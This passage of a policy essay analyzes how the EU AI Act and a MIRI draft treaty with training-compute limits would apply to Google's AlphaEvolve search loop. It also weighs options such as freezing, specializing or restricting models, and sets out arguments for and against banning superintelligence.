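A rule could apply to the language model, to the search loop around it, or to what people use the system for. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes.

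Gemini meets the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and still does when it runs inside AlphaEvolve. As its provider, Google has duties under the Act whether customers use it through a chatbot or a search loop. The duties are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

AlphaEvolve's status is less clear, and the Act has no separate category for a search loop. AlphaEvolve is based on a general-purpose model, so its status depends on whether it can serve a variety of purposes. Customers have used it to plan delivery routes and simulate molecules, which suggests that it can. But a lawyer could argue that its only purpose is to improve programs that a computer can score.

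These definitions determine who has to document, test and report what. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban any level of intelligence. It shows that a law can distinguish a model from the system built on it, which a ban on superintelligence would also need to do.

### What a draft treaty would cover

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky reviewed in 2012. They have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can predict reliably what a model will be able to do before it is trained, the draft limits the amount of computation used in training:

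| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Banned |

Training the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b took about four and five times as much compute, respectively, as these limits allow. Google has not published a figure for Gemini, but it is almost certainly far higher. The draft would let people keep using existing models, so AlphaEvolve could keep the Gemini models it has. Google could not train a new one on the same scale.

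The search loop mostly falls outside the limits. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, the adjustable values in its neural network. AlphaEvolve sends prompts to Gemini without changing Gemini's parameters. The draft also restricts the methods developers use to create leading models, but it explicitly excludes prompting from this restriction. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals like this one, notes disagreement over whether limits should also count the computation used after the main training and in running the model.

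Some searches would still count as training, because systems such as ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover change the model as they search. Their runs are small, though. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would have to run at full speed for about 2,800 hours to reach 10^22 operations, and TTT-Discover's budget of about $500 per problem would pay for far less than that.

The case is harder when AlphaEvolve evolves the code that trains a neural network, and the evaluator trains a new network to test each version. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", which test many training settings, if they update parameters. A regulator could reasonably treat the whole search as one training run. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. If those were H100 hours at full speed, a search would need approval at 29 candidates and be banned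 at about 2,800. Each candidate would fall far below both limits if counted separately.

The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 such chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The encryption search ran on 100 of Google's smaller chips, which together have the power of about 20 H100s. The treaty would have allowed the search, but only in a facility where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

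Scher and colleagues want to stop more capable general models "while still allowing safe and beneficial narrow AI models". Their draft lets the technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, though either the United States or China could veto an exception. The draft's 20 definitions don't include "narrow", so officials would have to decide whether a system like AlphaEvolve qualifies, and they would reach different answers depending on which meaning of the word they used.

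### Freezing, specializing or restricting

Governments that wanted to keep systems like AlphaEvolve could freeze general models at their present level, replace them with specialized code models, or restrict the tasks people may give them.

Freezing is the simplest option to carry out because the models already exist, but it gives up whatever stronger models would have found. Its main weakness is that a frozen model can still be built into a more capable system, as AlphaEvolve and Google's agent teams show.

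The number of copies of a model also matters. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese press report on the DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, summarizes the paper's central claim that superintelligence could emerge from growing computing power even if models never rose above human level. If the number of copies grew tenfold each year, 1,000 copies would become 100 million in five years. The scenario assumes a model that matches people in all areas, which AlphaEvolve does not need. But a freeze on models would not be enough to prevent this scenario, so a government would also have to limit the computing power available to run models.

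The date of the freeze also matters. Scher and colleagues want to stop before any model can automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. They wrote in 2025, when the best models were much weaker. If Kavukcuoglu's account is more accurate than the October report, a freeze at the level of late 2026 might already be too late for their plan.

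A specialized code model would lack abilities that the search does not need, and this approach can work within the draft treaty's limits. FunSearch beat the earlier cap set bound using StarCoder, a code model with 15 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 9 × 10^22 operations, which the draft would allow with approval.

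AlphaEvolve would probably suffer more than FunSearch from switching to a specialized code model, since such a model might make poor use of the papers and advice in its prompts. The specialized model might also still be unsafe, because programming is one of the main skills in AI research. An excellent code model that knows nothing about history or law might still be very good at building stronger AI, which is the ability that matters most to people who worry mainly about self-improvement.

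Restricting tasks addresses that worry directly. Google could go on using AlphaEvolve for chemistry and geometry but not for training Gemini. The companies that would have to accept the rule would lose faster training and better AI chips, which are valuable to them. A rule against using the loop on any AI would also forbid the improvements in genomics, power grids and disaster prediction described in Google DeepMind's May 2026 report, because those were all improvements to AI models. A rule that allowed work on narrow AI and forbade work on general AI would keep them, but it would again need a definition of "narrow", and better training methods can carry over from one kind of model to the other.

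Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Inspectors who monitor chips may be able to tell training from ordinary use, but searches for a better training method and for a better delivery route could both look like ordinary use. Google could examine the starting programs and evaluators that its cloud customers submit, but nobody can check those of a person who runs OpenEvolve at home with a downloaded model.

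The draft treaty partly addresses this problem by controlling how the results are used. A training run of more than 10^22 operations could use only approved methods, so a company that secretly evolved a better training method could not openly use it on a large model. Faster code would also matter less, because the limit is on operations, not hours, so a company could reach it sooner but could not exceed it.

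The options work best together. A freeze on large-scale training would keep AlphaEvolve's products from being used to train stronger models, while the existing Gemini models could continue to work on almost any other task. That would come close to satisfying the third claim, but it would require an inspection system that does not exist yet. The rule would distinguish using a model from training a new one, which is easier to check than whether a system is narrow.

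### The case for and against

Scher and colleagues base their case mainly on the danger of extinction. They consider even a 10% chance unacceptable, and argue that regulators in other fields require strict precautions against disasters that are far smaller and far less likely. In a 2023 survey, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Of these researchers, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, while most put it lower.

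They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead in AI, burden industry, and create powers that a government could abuse. On the risk of abuse, they argue that continuing as now is worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also recognize that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

One objection to a long ban is that stronger AI could help make AI safe, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble, since the early systems doing the safety research might be unsafe or not good enough at it. Another objection is that society usually manages dangerous technologies by building defenses. They answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than any defense.

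AlphaEvolve is most relevant to the objection that a ban on superintelligence would forfeit its benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. If that is right, a great many people would die during a decades-long ban who could otherwise have been saved. AlphaEvolve would make up for little of this loss, because most of the work would be on problems whose solutions it cannot score. Defenders of a ban can reply that specialized systems such as AlphaFold would also continue, and that the lives lost to a delay must be weighed against the risk superintelligence poses to everyone.

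With AlphaEvolve available, a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice less in some fields, but the system's results don't show how likely a catastrophe is. People who think the risk is negligible have no reason to accept even a small loss, and those who put it at 10% would probably support a ban even if AlphaEvolve had never found anything. Its record should matter most to people who take the risk seriously but are unsure whether avoiding it is worth the loss.
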